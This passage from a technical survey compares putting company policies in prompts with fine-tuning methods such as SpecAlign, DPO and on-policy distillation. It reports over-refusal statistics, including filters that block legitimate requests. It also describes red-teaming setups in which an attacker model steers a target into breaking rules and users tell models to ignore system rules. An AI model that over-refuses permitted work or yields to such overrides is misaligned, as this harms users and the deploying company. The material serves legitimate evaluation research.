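| Qwen3 8B | 17.7 (60.2) | 1.8 (10.3) | 1.7 | 84.4 |

For a single request, putting the policy in the prompt removes about 98% of GPT-4o's strict violations. That leaves a rate of 0.2%, which training could hardly improve. The small models have more room for improvement. Llama 3.1 8B still gives a borderline or worse answer to one prohibited request in eight.

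An ordinary content filter would not have helped, because an edited essay is harmless in itself. Varshney and colleagues ran one that looks for violence, abuse and similar harms, and it flagged at most 0.4% of any model's answers as unsafe, even without the policy in the prompt.

The results are much worse in the last column, where one language model plans a conversation meant to lead to a violation, and another writes the user's messages and adapts them to the replies. The conversation stops at the first strict violation or after seven turns. E-learning was one of the three industries in which GPT-4o broke the most rules.

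Conversation length alone doesn't explain the failures. In the ordinary conversations, two to four allowed requests came before the prohibited one, and five of the six models did no worse than on a single request. A good score on single requests also doesn't predict a good score under attack. Qwen3 32B broke fewer rules than Llama 3.3 70B on single requests, but about twice as many as Llama in adversarial conversations. A company that tests its prompt only with single requests could therefore choose the wrong model.

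### What "84% broken" means

The adversarial figures count rules, and a rule counts as broken if any of five attempts succeeds. This makes them higher than the chance that one conversation ends in a violation. If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability p, then

share of rules broken = 1 − (1 − p)⁵,

so GPT-4o's 25.1% would correspond to a p of about 5.6%, and Qwen3 8B's 84.4% to about 31%. Real attempts are not independent, because some rules are easier to break than others. All that follows for certain is that between 5.0% and 25.1% of the attempts on GPT-4o succeeded. The lower figure applies if each broken rule gave way only once, and the higher one if it gave way every time.

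The single-request figures count individual answers instead. If they also counted a failure in any of five answers, GPT-4o's 0.2% could rise to 1% at most, so a wide gap would remain. The tutoring company should probably look at the any-of-five figure, because students can try again as often as they like and tell their friends what worked. A company that wants to know how many of its conversations will contain a violation needs the rate per conversation among ordinary users, who rarely plan an attack.

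The figures also depend on the judge. To check it, two people graded a sample of GPT-4o's answers from the adversarial conversations. Varshney and colleagues report the agreement as kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance. Its usual form is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The correction matters most when one label is rare. Two graders who each call 95% of answers compliant will agree on 90.5% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% would give a kappa of only about 0.05.

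Kappa was 0.73 between the two people and 0.51 between the judge and the people. The judge had labelled half of the sample as violations, so chance agreement (pₑ) is 0.5. A kappa of 0.51 therefore means agreement on about 75% of the answers. The sample had only 26 answers, so the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.8.

Some of the disagreements suggest that the adversarial figures are too high. The judge had counted answers as violations when they contained only generic or fictional information, and some of the attacks had little to do with the rule they were meant to test. Even rare judging errors can inflate the figures, because each rule can involve 35 graded answers (five conversations of seven turns). If the judge wrongly gave a 5 to 0.5% of compliant answers, a model that never broke a rule would still appear to break 16% of them (1 − 0.995³⁵). Judging errors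 could therefore explain much of GPT-4o's 25.1%, but they are unlikely to explain most of Qwen3 8B's 84.4%.

### Whether newer models hold out better

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the adversarial test on 2026 models, so the evidence that the gap has narrowed is indirect.

The clearest comparison of old and new models comes from questions about images. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, Yeo and Kim (2026) put a rule in the system message, the part of the prompt that the company writes. The rule might set a persona or an output format. In half of the tests, the user then told the model to ignore the rule. GPT-4o followed the rule in 52.5% of cases without that instruction and 30.4% with it. GPT-5.4 followed it in 83.5% and 83.3% of cases, respectively. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, fell from 60.9% to 8.4%.

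Results on text are similar. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tests 32 model configurations on single messages in which the user's request conflicts with the system message. Average compliance was 84.6%, with 98.3% for GPT-5.4 and 60.4% for the open model Qwen3 235B.

Models have probably improved partly because providers now train them to rank a company's instructions above a user's. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-5-Mini. During reinforcement learning, an attacking model wrote user messages that conflicted with a higher-ranking rule, and a short program checked whether the answer still obeyed the rule. Some tasks were harmless requests that only looked forbidden, to discourage over-refusal. Training raised average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness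 against human attackers who adapted to the model from 63.8% to 88.2%. On one test, in which a mathematics tutor may give hints but must not reveal the answer, the pass rate rose from 96% to 99%.

The training had a small alignment tax. The model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, stayed at 83%, but its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. A company that puts its policies in a prompt still depends on fine-tuning that someone else did and paid for.

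Most of these tests involve a single message, whereas PBSuite's high failure rates came from longer exchanges. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tested two newer models over five turns of developing an idea under a fixed constraint, while the user pressed for changes. GPT-5.4 broke the constraint in at most 21.1% of runs at any turn. Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, broke it in 42.1% of runs at the first turn, 78.9% at the second and 86.8% at the fifth. Both models could still state the constraint when asked, so they had not forgotten it. The percentages are rough because each condition had only 38 runs, but the difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance.

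The gap has probably narrowed for the best models and remains wide for the cheaper ones, which companies are most likely to fine-tune. Even the best still fail in long conversations with users who aren't attacking them. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 current models customer-service cases governed by company policies, with simulated customers of different temperaments. Gemini 3.8 scored 94.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 85.8%, GPT-6 Astra 82.7% and MiniMax M3 22.7%. These scores measure whether the model resolved the case as the policy requires, so some failures are due to incompetence rather than policy violations.

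### Over-refusal and overlapping rules

Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test allowed requests. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both allowed and prohibited requests for eight invented organisations, again with the policy in the prompt. Over-refusal was rare. Seven models correctly handled 97.5–99.8% of plainly allowed requests and 79.7–96.6% of allowed requests that resembled prohibited ones.

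On plainly prohibited requests, however, the same models scored only 13–40%, which seems to contradict PBSuite. The scoring partly explains this. Choi and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it explicitly refuses and keeps to the policy. If a customer asks a car maker's chatbot to compare a car with a rival's, and the chatbot describes only its own car, the answer fails, although PBSuite's judge would probably pass it. But many of the failed answers did break the policy. On disguised versions of prohibited requests, the commercial models' most common failure was to refuse but then supply the prohibited content.

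Models also have trouble with requests where several rules interact. Liu and colleagues, who generated their policies in the same way as PBSuite, found error rates of 2.4–4.2% on requests governed by one rule and 15.9–49.3% when the same rules applied together. An error was either a violation or a failure to give help that the policy allows. For example, if a student asks the tutor why a paragraph feels slow and also wants it fixed, the tutor should explain the problem without editing the paragraph. Requests with several rules that did not interact had an error rate of only 1.3%, so the number of rules did not cause the trouble.

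Of 1,000 exchanges from one company's working chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one rule. Human graders found errors in 29.0% of these, compared with 9.4% of exchanges that involved a single rule. Both error rates are far above PBSuite's single-request rates.

Prompting can also reduce capability, even though it changes no weights. Yeo and Kim found that adding a system message cut accuracy on the underlying visual questions by 30–70%. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 52.4%. Many of their rules specify the form of the answer, which probably reduces capability more than a rule of conduct like the tutor's. A fair comparison with fine-tuning should still measure the prompted model's capability with the policy in the prompt.

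A company whose prompt falls short can first try rewording it. McCauley and colleagues added clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, and average compliance on direct challenges rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Choi and colleagues found that a firmer instruction to refuse had almost no effect. They also tried a filter, which stopped more than 96% of plainly prohibited requests and 54–61% of disguised ones but blocked many legitimate requests. GPT-5's score on allowed requests that resemble prohibited ones fell from 96.6% to 37.2%.

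Wu and colleagues compared prompting with training on the same safety policy. Choi and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on company rules, in which they trained LoRA adapters on seven of their eight organisations and tested them on the other, a telecoms company. The score on disguised prohibited requests rose from 0% to 60–62%, about as high as with the filter, and the model still answered most of the allowed requests.

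## Preference pairs generated from a specification: SpecAlign

A company that wants to train its policy into a model's weights needs training examples, and a rulebook contains few or none. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) automatically generates preference pairs from a written rulebook. Each pair consists of a request, an answer that follows the rules and an answer that breaks at least one. After training three open models on such pairs, the researchers reported that compliance rose and general ability held steady. The evidence that compliance rose is reasonably good. The evidence on general ability comes from tests that seem to have had only 59 questions each, which is too few to detect anything but a very large loss.

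### From rules to pairs

The rulebook is a list of roughly 150 short rules, which Wang and colleagues say they based on OpenAI's Model Spec. (Some of them, such as the rule against offending a non-Western audience, look more like Anthropic's constitution of 2023.) Each rule gets four tags:

- Direction: whether the rule encourages a behaviour or forbids one.
- Stage: the point at which the rule applies, from the assistant's basic identity, through understanding the request and writing the answer, to a final check.
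- Domain: the subject, such as privacy or truthfulness.
- Family: a cluster of rules with similar meanings.

GPT-4o-mini assigned the directions and domains, and human checkers agreed with about 98% and 95% of them. Two people assigned the stages by hand.

The method then draws 8 to 13 rules to form a smaller specification. Each draw must include at least one rule from every stage, limit the share of encouraging rules, and cover a range of domains and families. One eight-rule specification in the paper requires the assistant, among other things, to be warm and gentle, keep refusals to about a sentence, avoid erotica and gore, and show "big-picture thinking" about the user's long-term goals.

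Rules can conflict, so the method ranks them by priority. Rules from earlier stages come first. Within a stage, prohibitions outrank encouragements. Ties are broken by putting rules with exceptions ahead of rules without them, and then detailed rules ahead of vague ones. This ranking has little to do with the levels of authority in OpenAI's document. For example, the rule against implying that the assistant has a body outranks the ban on sexual content involving minors, because the first belongs to stage one and the second to stage three. A company should replace this ranking with its own.

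The method uses language models in opposing roles to find violations. A planner and an attacker see the rules and write a request that makes one of them easy to break. A defender answers the request, and a judge checks the answer against the rules. If the answer complies, the attacker tries again, for up to five rounds. A store of earlier successes steers the planner towards new kinds of request, and the attacker and defender swap roles after each success. Once the judge finds a violation, the model to be trained answers the same request with the rules in its prompt, and that answer becomes the compliant half of the pair.

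The defender's instructions ask for a helpful and safe answer but do not contain the rules, so many violations are answers an ordinary assistant would give. The search would be almost unnecessary for the writing tutor, because nearly any assistant that doesn't know the rule will correct a paragraph on request. The company would need to put more effort into pairs for allowed requests, in which the worse answer is a needless refusal.

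Some of the violations are doubtful. In one printed example, a clinic director must decide whether to accept a donor's money in return for treating the donor's client first. The defender's answer covers medical ethics, triage, other sources of funding, and the question of how the deal might affect community trust in the long term. The judge still marked it as a violation for lack of big-picture thinking. The judge is instructed to flag even subtle violations and to err on the side of flagging, so the training probably pushes the model away from some good answers.

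The procedure has no automatic check on the compliant answer. Wang and colleagues had two students and GPT-5.2 review a sample of finished pairs, and all three agreed in 93.7% of cases. This figure measures consistency among the reviewers, and the paper does not report how often they found the labels correct.

The two answers in a pair also come from different models, so the trained model could learn to avoid the defender's style instead of learning the rule. *More is Less* (2025) found this kind of problem in safety training with pairs drawn from several models. A linear classifier could easily tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and models trained on pairs they had written entirely themselves were safer. Wang and colleagues counter that the two answers in their pairs are very similar in meaning, but such answers can still differ in style. A company could avoid this risk by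 having its own model write both answers, one with the policy in the prompt and one without.

### The DPO loss

SpecAlign trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the reinforcement learning objective used for InstructGPT. With β again as the price of moving away from a reference model q, the best possible model p for any reward r satisfies

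r(x, y) = β log [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ] + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) depends only on the request x. The probability that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between the two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. This leaves a loss that needs no reward model:

loss = − log σ( β log [ p(y⁺ | x) / q(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ p(y⁻ | x) / q(y⁻ | x) ] ),

where y⁺ is the compliant answer, y⁻ is the violating one and σ is the logistic function.

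Suppose a student asks the tutor to correct a paragraph. The compliant answer explains what a run-on sentence is, and the violating answer supplies the corrected paragraph. The table gives invented log-probabilities for both answers before training and after each of two possible training runs, with β = 0.1 as in SpecAlign.

| | Start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the compliant answer | −40 | −38 | −45 |
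| Log-probability of the violating answer | −35 | −43 | −50 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

At the start p equals q, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The model is about 148 times (e⁵) as likely to write the corrected paragraph (the violating answer) as the explanation (the compliant one). In outcome A, the explanation's log-probability rises by 2 and the corrected paragraph's falls by 8. The quantity inside σ is therefore 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. The explanation is now about 148 times as likely as the corrected paragraph.

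Outcome B has the same loss, although the compliant answer has become *less* likely. The loss measures only the gap between the two answers, so training can reduce it by making both less probable, provided the violating answer's probability falls much further. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than either. DPO could therefore damage a model even as its training loss falls.

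The updates from a pair get smaller as the model learns it. Their size is proportional to σ(−gap), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 in outcome A. With a smaller β, they shrink later because the model has to move further from q to produce the same gap.

Rafailov and colleagues recommend starting from a model that has already been trained on the preferred answers, and SpecAlign includes such a step. But the paper's main text and appendix describe different training procedures. In the main text, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 4,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, is followed by joint SFT and DPO in a ratio of 1:3. In the appendix, SFT on Alpaca is followed by SFT on 2,000 compliant answers, then DPO on the remaining pairs. The largest specification has only 720 pairs, so the 2,000 answers can't have come from one specification. If Wang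 and colleagues pooled pairs from several specifications for this step, their ten experiments were less separate than they appear.

### Gains in compliance

Wang and colleagues built ten specifications with 277 to 720 pairs each and trained each of the three models on each specification separately. GPT-4o-mini then graded answers to new requests, scoring them from 0 to 1 on every rule. The table shows the mean scores over the ten specifications.

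| Starting model | Before | After | Gain on individual specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.02 to 0.23 |

The paper's text describes its gains of 1.8% to 26.9% as absolute, but they are relative. The 26.9% is Llama's rise from 0.52 to 0.66 on the first specification, a gain of 14 points. Still, the score rose in all 30 combinations of model and specification, which would almost never happen by chance.

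The scores are not adherence rates, because the grading instructions have no "not applicable" option, so irrelevant rules presumably earn full marks. If a request tests two of ten rules and the model breaks both, it could still score 0.80. The judge also grades each rule independently, without regard to priority, so when two rules conflict, an answer that correctly follows the more important one loses marks on the other.

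Human reviewers accepted 96.9% of the judge's rule scores, but they saw those scores before deciding, which made them more likely to agree than if they had graded independently. All the gains are based on one judge's scores, and scores can shift noticeably between judges.

Wang and colleagues also trained a baseline with SFT alone on Alpaca, which contains nothing about the specifications. It was consistently less compliant than SpecAlign, so general instruction training doesn't account for the gains. SFT on the compliant halves of the pairs would be a more informative comparison, because it would show whether the violating halves add anything. The paper also doesn't test the starting model with the rules in its prompt, which requires no training. That model wrote the compliant answers, so it might do just as well.

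Compliance peaked at an SFT:DPO ratio of 1:3, with a gain of 0.10, and fell when the share of DPO rose further. Wang and colleagues chose this ratio using the compliance score and mention no separate set of requests to choose it, so the peak may partly reflect tuning to the test requests.

The paper also compares optimizers on Llama. GRPO and RLOO, reinforcement learning methods that sample several answers to a request and favour those with above-average rewards, both scored lower than DPO on the same preference data. Two other ways of constructing data also scored lower: SPIN, in which a model learns from its own earlier answers, and DebateGPT, in which models learn from debates with one another. These results are charts for a single model, with no error bars described, so they are weak evidence that DPO is the better optimizer for policies in general. Removing the attacker-defender setup,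 the store of past successes or the role swap also lowered the score, though every reduced version still beat the starting model.

### The cost of the data

Each successful pair cost an average of $0.0382 in language model fees. At that price, the data for one specification cost between $11 (277 pairs) and $28 (720 pairs), and the data for all ten cost about $218. Nearly two-thirds of the money went to the two GPT-5.2 judges, one for compliance and one for quality. The defender, GLM-4.5-Air, cost almost nothing.

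Wang and colleagues chose a defender from the GLM family because it broke the rules more often than stronger models. GPT-5.2 produced few usable violations. They have released the SpecAlign software, which can generate pairs with local models or models from several providers.

The price per pair leaves out:

- attempts that fail, which run for five rounds instead of the two that a successful attempt takes on average
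- the compliant answer
- writing and tagging the rules
- human checks of the pairs
- computation for training
- building and grading the tests

Failed attempts could affect the data budget most. Each failed attempt probably costs about nine cents, so if half of all attempts failed, a usable pair would cost roughly 12 cents and a specification $34 to $89. That is still far less than the $1,000 that the tutor's requirement sheet allows for a change to the rule. Labour and testing would take up most of that budget, and a company that cuts testing to save money may miss damage caused by the training.

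### Capability scores from 59 questions

Wang and colleagues checked for such damage with three benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and MT-Bench uses a judge to rate conversations from 1 to 10. None of the 30 trained models scored below its starting model on any of the three. The researchers conclude that training on specifications preserves general capability.

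Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of test questions, but the scores suggest that most tests used 59, because nearly every percentage in the capability and safety results is a multiple of 1/59. For example, Qwen3-8B's 13.56% on IFEval is 8/59, Llama's 11.86% is 7/59, and GPT-oss-20B's 1.69% on SimpleQA is 1/59. The main exception is Llama's over-refusal rate on XSTest, which fits the benchmark's full set of 450 prompts. Since 200 of those prompts are unsafe requests that a model should refuse, Llama's rate may count correct refusals as over-refusals.

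Each of the 59 questions is worth 1.7 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score s on n questions as √( s(1 − s)/n ), which is about 6.5 points when s is near 50%. The formula is unreliable at very low scores. For one correct answer in 59, the usual 95% interval runs from −1.6% to 5.0%, even though a score can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, which here runs from 0.3% to 9.0%.

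SimpleQA could hardly have shown a loss, because Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B each started with one correct answer and could fall by at most 1.7 points.

The IFEval scores have a bigger problem. Another laboratory, Thinking Machines, measured about 85% for Qwen3-8B, which would be 50 correct answers out of 59 instead of 8. That difference is too large to be chance. It probably comes from how Wang and colleagues ran or scored the test, because the other two models also did extremely badly.

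One possible explanation is a limit on the length of answers. The training cut all texts at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the tests may have done the same. Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B normally write out their reasoning first, so they could have reached the limit before answering. Training on short, direct answers would then raise their scores without making them more capable. This might also explain why GPT-oss-20B's MT-Bench rating rose from 5.39 to as much as 8.29, a surprising gain from a few hundred pairs about rules. But Llama scored only 12% on IFEval even though it doesn't reason at length before answering, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. An unusually hard sample of questions or a scoring fault could also have contributed.

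The evidence on over-refusal is somewhat stronger. On FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, Llama's score rose from 61% to between 76% and 83%. That is a gain of 9 to 13 questions out of 59, and because it was repeated across ten specifications, it is unlikely to be noise alone. The doubt about answer length applies here too for the two reasoning models, since an unfinished answer can look like a refusal. None of the tests is dedicated to mathematics, programming or reading comprehension.

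### How many questions a two-point loss requires

The tutor's requirement sheet allows a drop of at most 2 points on any capability test. The number of questions and the way the company compares the two models determine whether a test can detect a drop that small.

Both models answer the same questions, and most questions are easy or hard for both, so the two scores are not independent, although the simplest comparison treats them as if they were. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a paired test that uses only the questions on which the models differ. Let b be the number that only the starting model answers correctly, and c the number that only the trained model does. If training has done no harm, each of these b + c questions is equally likely to fall in either group, so the p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c fair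 coin tosses.

Suppose both models answer 1,500 questions and 150 results flip, 90 for the worse and 60 for the better. The score falls by 30/1,500, or 2 points. The paired test gives a p-value of about 0.009, which is strong evidence of a loss. If the scores are near 50%, treating the two scores as independent gives a p-value of about 0.14 from the same answers, and the company would probably dismiss the fall as noise.

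The number of questions needed follows from the formula that Kübler and colleagues give for the power of the test. For a loss δ and a share f of questions that flip,

N ≈ f × (1.645 + 0.842)² / δ².

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the loss. For the unpaired comparison, f gives way to the sum of the two models' variances, s(1 − s) for each, which is 0.5 when both score near 50%. With δ = 0.02, the results are:

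| Comparison | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Paired, 5% of results flip | about 770 |
| Paired, 10% flip | about 1,550 |
| Paired, 20% flip | about 3,090 |
| Unpaired, both models near 80% | about 4,950 |
| Unpaired, both models near 50% | about 7,730 |

The flip rate for a fine-tuned model is hard to predict. Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3% of results flipped when they ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a second time, because tiny rounding errors can change an answer. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 flipped 12.6%. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour on purpose, so a flip rate of 10% or more seems a sensible assumption.

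On 59 questions, a 10% flip rate means about six flips. All six would have to be losses for the paired test to reach significance, since five losses out of six give a p-value of 0.11. The test would therefore miss falls smaller than about 10 points. The full IFEval, with 541 prompts, could reliably detect a fall of about 3.4 points at the same flip rate, and running it takes little extra effort.

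Finding no statistically significant loss also doesn't prove that capability survived, because a small test can miss a real loss. To meet the tutor's requirement, the entire confidence interval for the loss must be below 2 points. If the true loss is zero, this takes about the number of questions in the table.

To shorten a test of 12,032 questions, Kübler and colleagues ran the starting model on it ten times with some randomness and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the test and kept 86–89% of the flips caused by two methods of compressing the model. Removing these questions is riskier when testing fine-tuning, which might damage an ability so reliable that the questions testing it were removed.

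Pooling several benchmarks is another option. Kübler and colleagues detected a fall of just 0.3 points in a larger Llama model by pooling about 20,000 questions from five benchmarks. They also use a second test, based on the most significant fall on any single benchmark. The company would need that test too, because the tutor's sheet applies its limit to each benchmark separately.

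## Adding company knowledge without losing instruction following: the Thinking Machines assistant

SpecAlign's capability tests were too small to show whether training had damaged its models. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes an October 2025 experiment in which training a model on the company's internal documents cut its instruction-following score almost in half. A second stage of training helped restore the score.

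The experiment taught the model company knowledge rather than a policy, and it did not measure policy violations. It is relevant here because training a model to follow a policy can cause the same kind of loss, which the second stage might repair.

### The loss and the recovery

Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still did what users asked. It started with Qwen3-8B, an open model that already followed instructions well. The company used two tests, IFEval and a set of questions about the documents.

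| Model | Internal questions | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the starting model | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The starting model had never seen the documents, so it could only guess at the answers.

The fall from 85% to 45% is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. The training loss measures only how well the model predicts the documents, so an update can destroy the model's ability to keep to a word limit without increasing the loss. Thinking Machines suspects that instruction following is especially fragile because the reinforcement learning that taught it changes only a small part of the network.

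Thinking Machines couldn't mix in the model's original training data, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, because Qwen's data wasn't available. Instead it had Qwen3-8B answer prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection. When this chat data made up 30% of the mix, the model scored 79% on IFEval but learned less about the company. No proportion preserved the original 85%. Training with a LoRA adapter didn't solve the problem either, since the model learned less and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

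Even training on chat data alone lowered the score. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B got worse at IFEval by training on *its own answers*, which is odd, because on average such training should change nothing. If the model gives answer y with probability p(y), the average update is

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The updates cancel out across all possible answers, but not exactly within a finite batch. The first batch therefore changes the model slightly, and the remaining answers come from the model as it was before that change. Thinking Machines believes these small errors may accumulate.

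The last stage used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher on the Tulu 3 prompts, with no documents. IFEval rose to 83%. The score on internal questions also rose, from 36% to 41%, presumably because the model became better at expressing what it had already learned.

The model trained with chat data mixed in scored 34 points higher on IFEval than the model trained on documents alone, and distillation added another four. Thinking Machines reports no score for applying distillation to the documents-only model, so the experiment doesn't show whether distillation can repair a 40-point loss. The remaining two-point gap is too small to distinguish from noise on IFEval's 541 prompts.

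### On-policy distillation step by step

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to match another (the teacher). The on-policy version repeats four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes, for each token, how likely it would have been to write that token after the same preceding text. It writes nothing itself, so this is quick.
3. Each token gets the reward log q − log p, where q is the teacher's probability for it and p is the student's.
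4. An update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

The average reward at any point in the answer is the negative of the reverse KL divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly.

Suppose a user asks for an answer entirely in lower case, and the vocabulary has only two tokens, "the" and "The". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The student, after training on documents full of ordinary sentences, gives them 0.5 each. Then

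KL(p ‖ q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.

If the student writes "the", the reward is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588. If it writes "The", the reward is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609. Either way, the update makes "the" more likely. A gradient step of size 1 on the student's log-odds raises the probability of "the" from 0.5 to 0.63, and the divergence falls to 0.253.

Forward KL swaps the two models:

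KL(q ‖ p) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

SFT on the teacher's answers minimises this quantity. The two directions differ most when one model is nearly certain and the other is not.

| Student's probability of "the" | Teacher's probability of "the" | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.637 | 1.614 |

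Reverse KL is large when the student often writes something the teacher almost never would, while forward KL is large when the student almost never writes something the teacher often would. Reverse KL looks like the better fit for a prohibition, because the tutoring company needs its assistant to stop writing corrected paragraphs and doesn't need it to learn every way of explaining a comma splice.

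However, on-policy distillation rewards only tokens that the student writes. If the student never writes the name of an internal project, distillation can't make that name more likely, so Thinking Machines first taught the student the documents through ordinary training.

Reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole answer. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 to an answer entirely in lower case and 0 to any other, and only one of four 200-token answers passes. The version of GRPO that *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each answer's reward. Every token of the successful answer then gets 0.75 and every token of the others gets −0.25, even if an answer failed because of a single capital letter. If all four answers fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing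 from them.

Grading each token gives more information, but the penalties don't always fall where a person would put them. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable by then. Similarly, if the tutor has already written "Here is your corrected paragraph:", even a teacher that follows the rule might assign the correction a fairly high probability, so most of the penalty would fall on the opening words.

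### What the cost figures leave out

The best-known figures for the compute used in on-policy distillation come from the Qwen team, and Thinking Machines quotes them. The starting model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from a larger model raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

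Thinking Machines got a similar result. It raised a model's score on the same problems from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimated, by extrapolating from a trend line, that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation.

These savings may not carry over to training on policies. The 1,800 hours don't include the time spent training the teacher, which already existed and was good at mathematics. A company with a new rule has no model that already follows it, although the starting model can sometimes serve as the teacher with the policy in its prompt. When the aim is only to recover lost abilities, the starting model is the teacher, so the company doesn't need to train one.

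Few companies would use 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning to stop a chatbot from editing essays. They would more likely use SFT or preference training, which took a few hours on one graphics processor in *ABC Align*. On-policy methods require more computation than SFT. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) report that their method takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time of SFT.

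### Does on-policy training forget less?

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison. The researchers trained the same models on the same tasks with SFT and with reinforcement learning. For SFT, they used only correct answers from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They then measured the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. The table gives both in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

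| Model and trained task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
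| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT on arithmetic puzzles also reduced Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, from 41.6% to zero. After GRPO, the win rate was 42.0%.

GRPO differs from SFT in several ways, so Chen and colleagues removed the differences one at a time. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, forgetting stayed about as low in most cases. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, learned less but forgot almost as little. The remaining difference was the source of the data. SFT on answers that the starting model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but SFT on answers that the model wrote afresh at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none. A company could use this second kind of SFT without reinforcement learning.

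This is puzzling because forward KL is supposed to keep a model's behaviour broad. The researchers explain it with a simulation in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. When the simulated model had only one curve, reverse KL caused more forgetting, reducing overlap with the old knowledge by 0.70, compared with 0.64 for forward KL. When the model had two curves, forward KL took probability from the old one to cover the new target, reducing the overlap by 0.12, while reverse KL moved the second curve to the new target and left the first nearly intact. Real language models have many kinds of behaviour, so the two-curve case is probably more realistic. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from anything the model already did. This shouldn't be a problem for the tutor's rule, because any general assistant can already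 explain grammar.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the Thinking Machines recovery stage. Their method, SDFT, skips the stage that causes the damage. The teacher is a copy of the model with a worked example in its prompt, and the student learns from the teacher without seeing the example. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on science questions, among other tasks.

| Training | Science questions | IFEval | Average of six earlier abilities |
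|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 32.1 | 74.3 | 65.5 |
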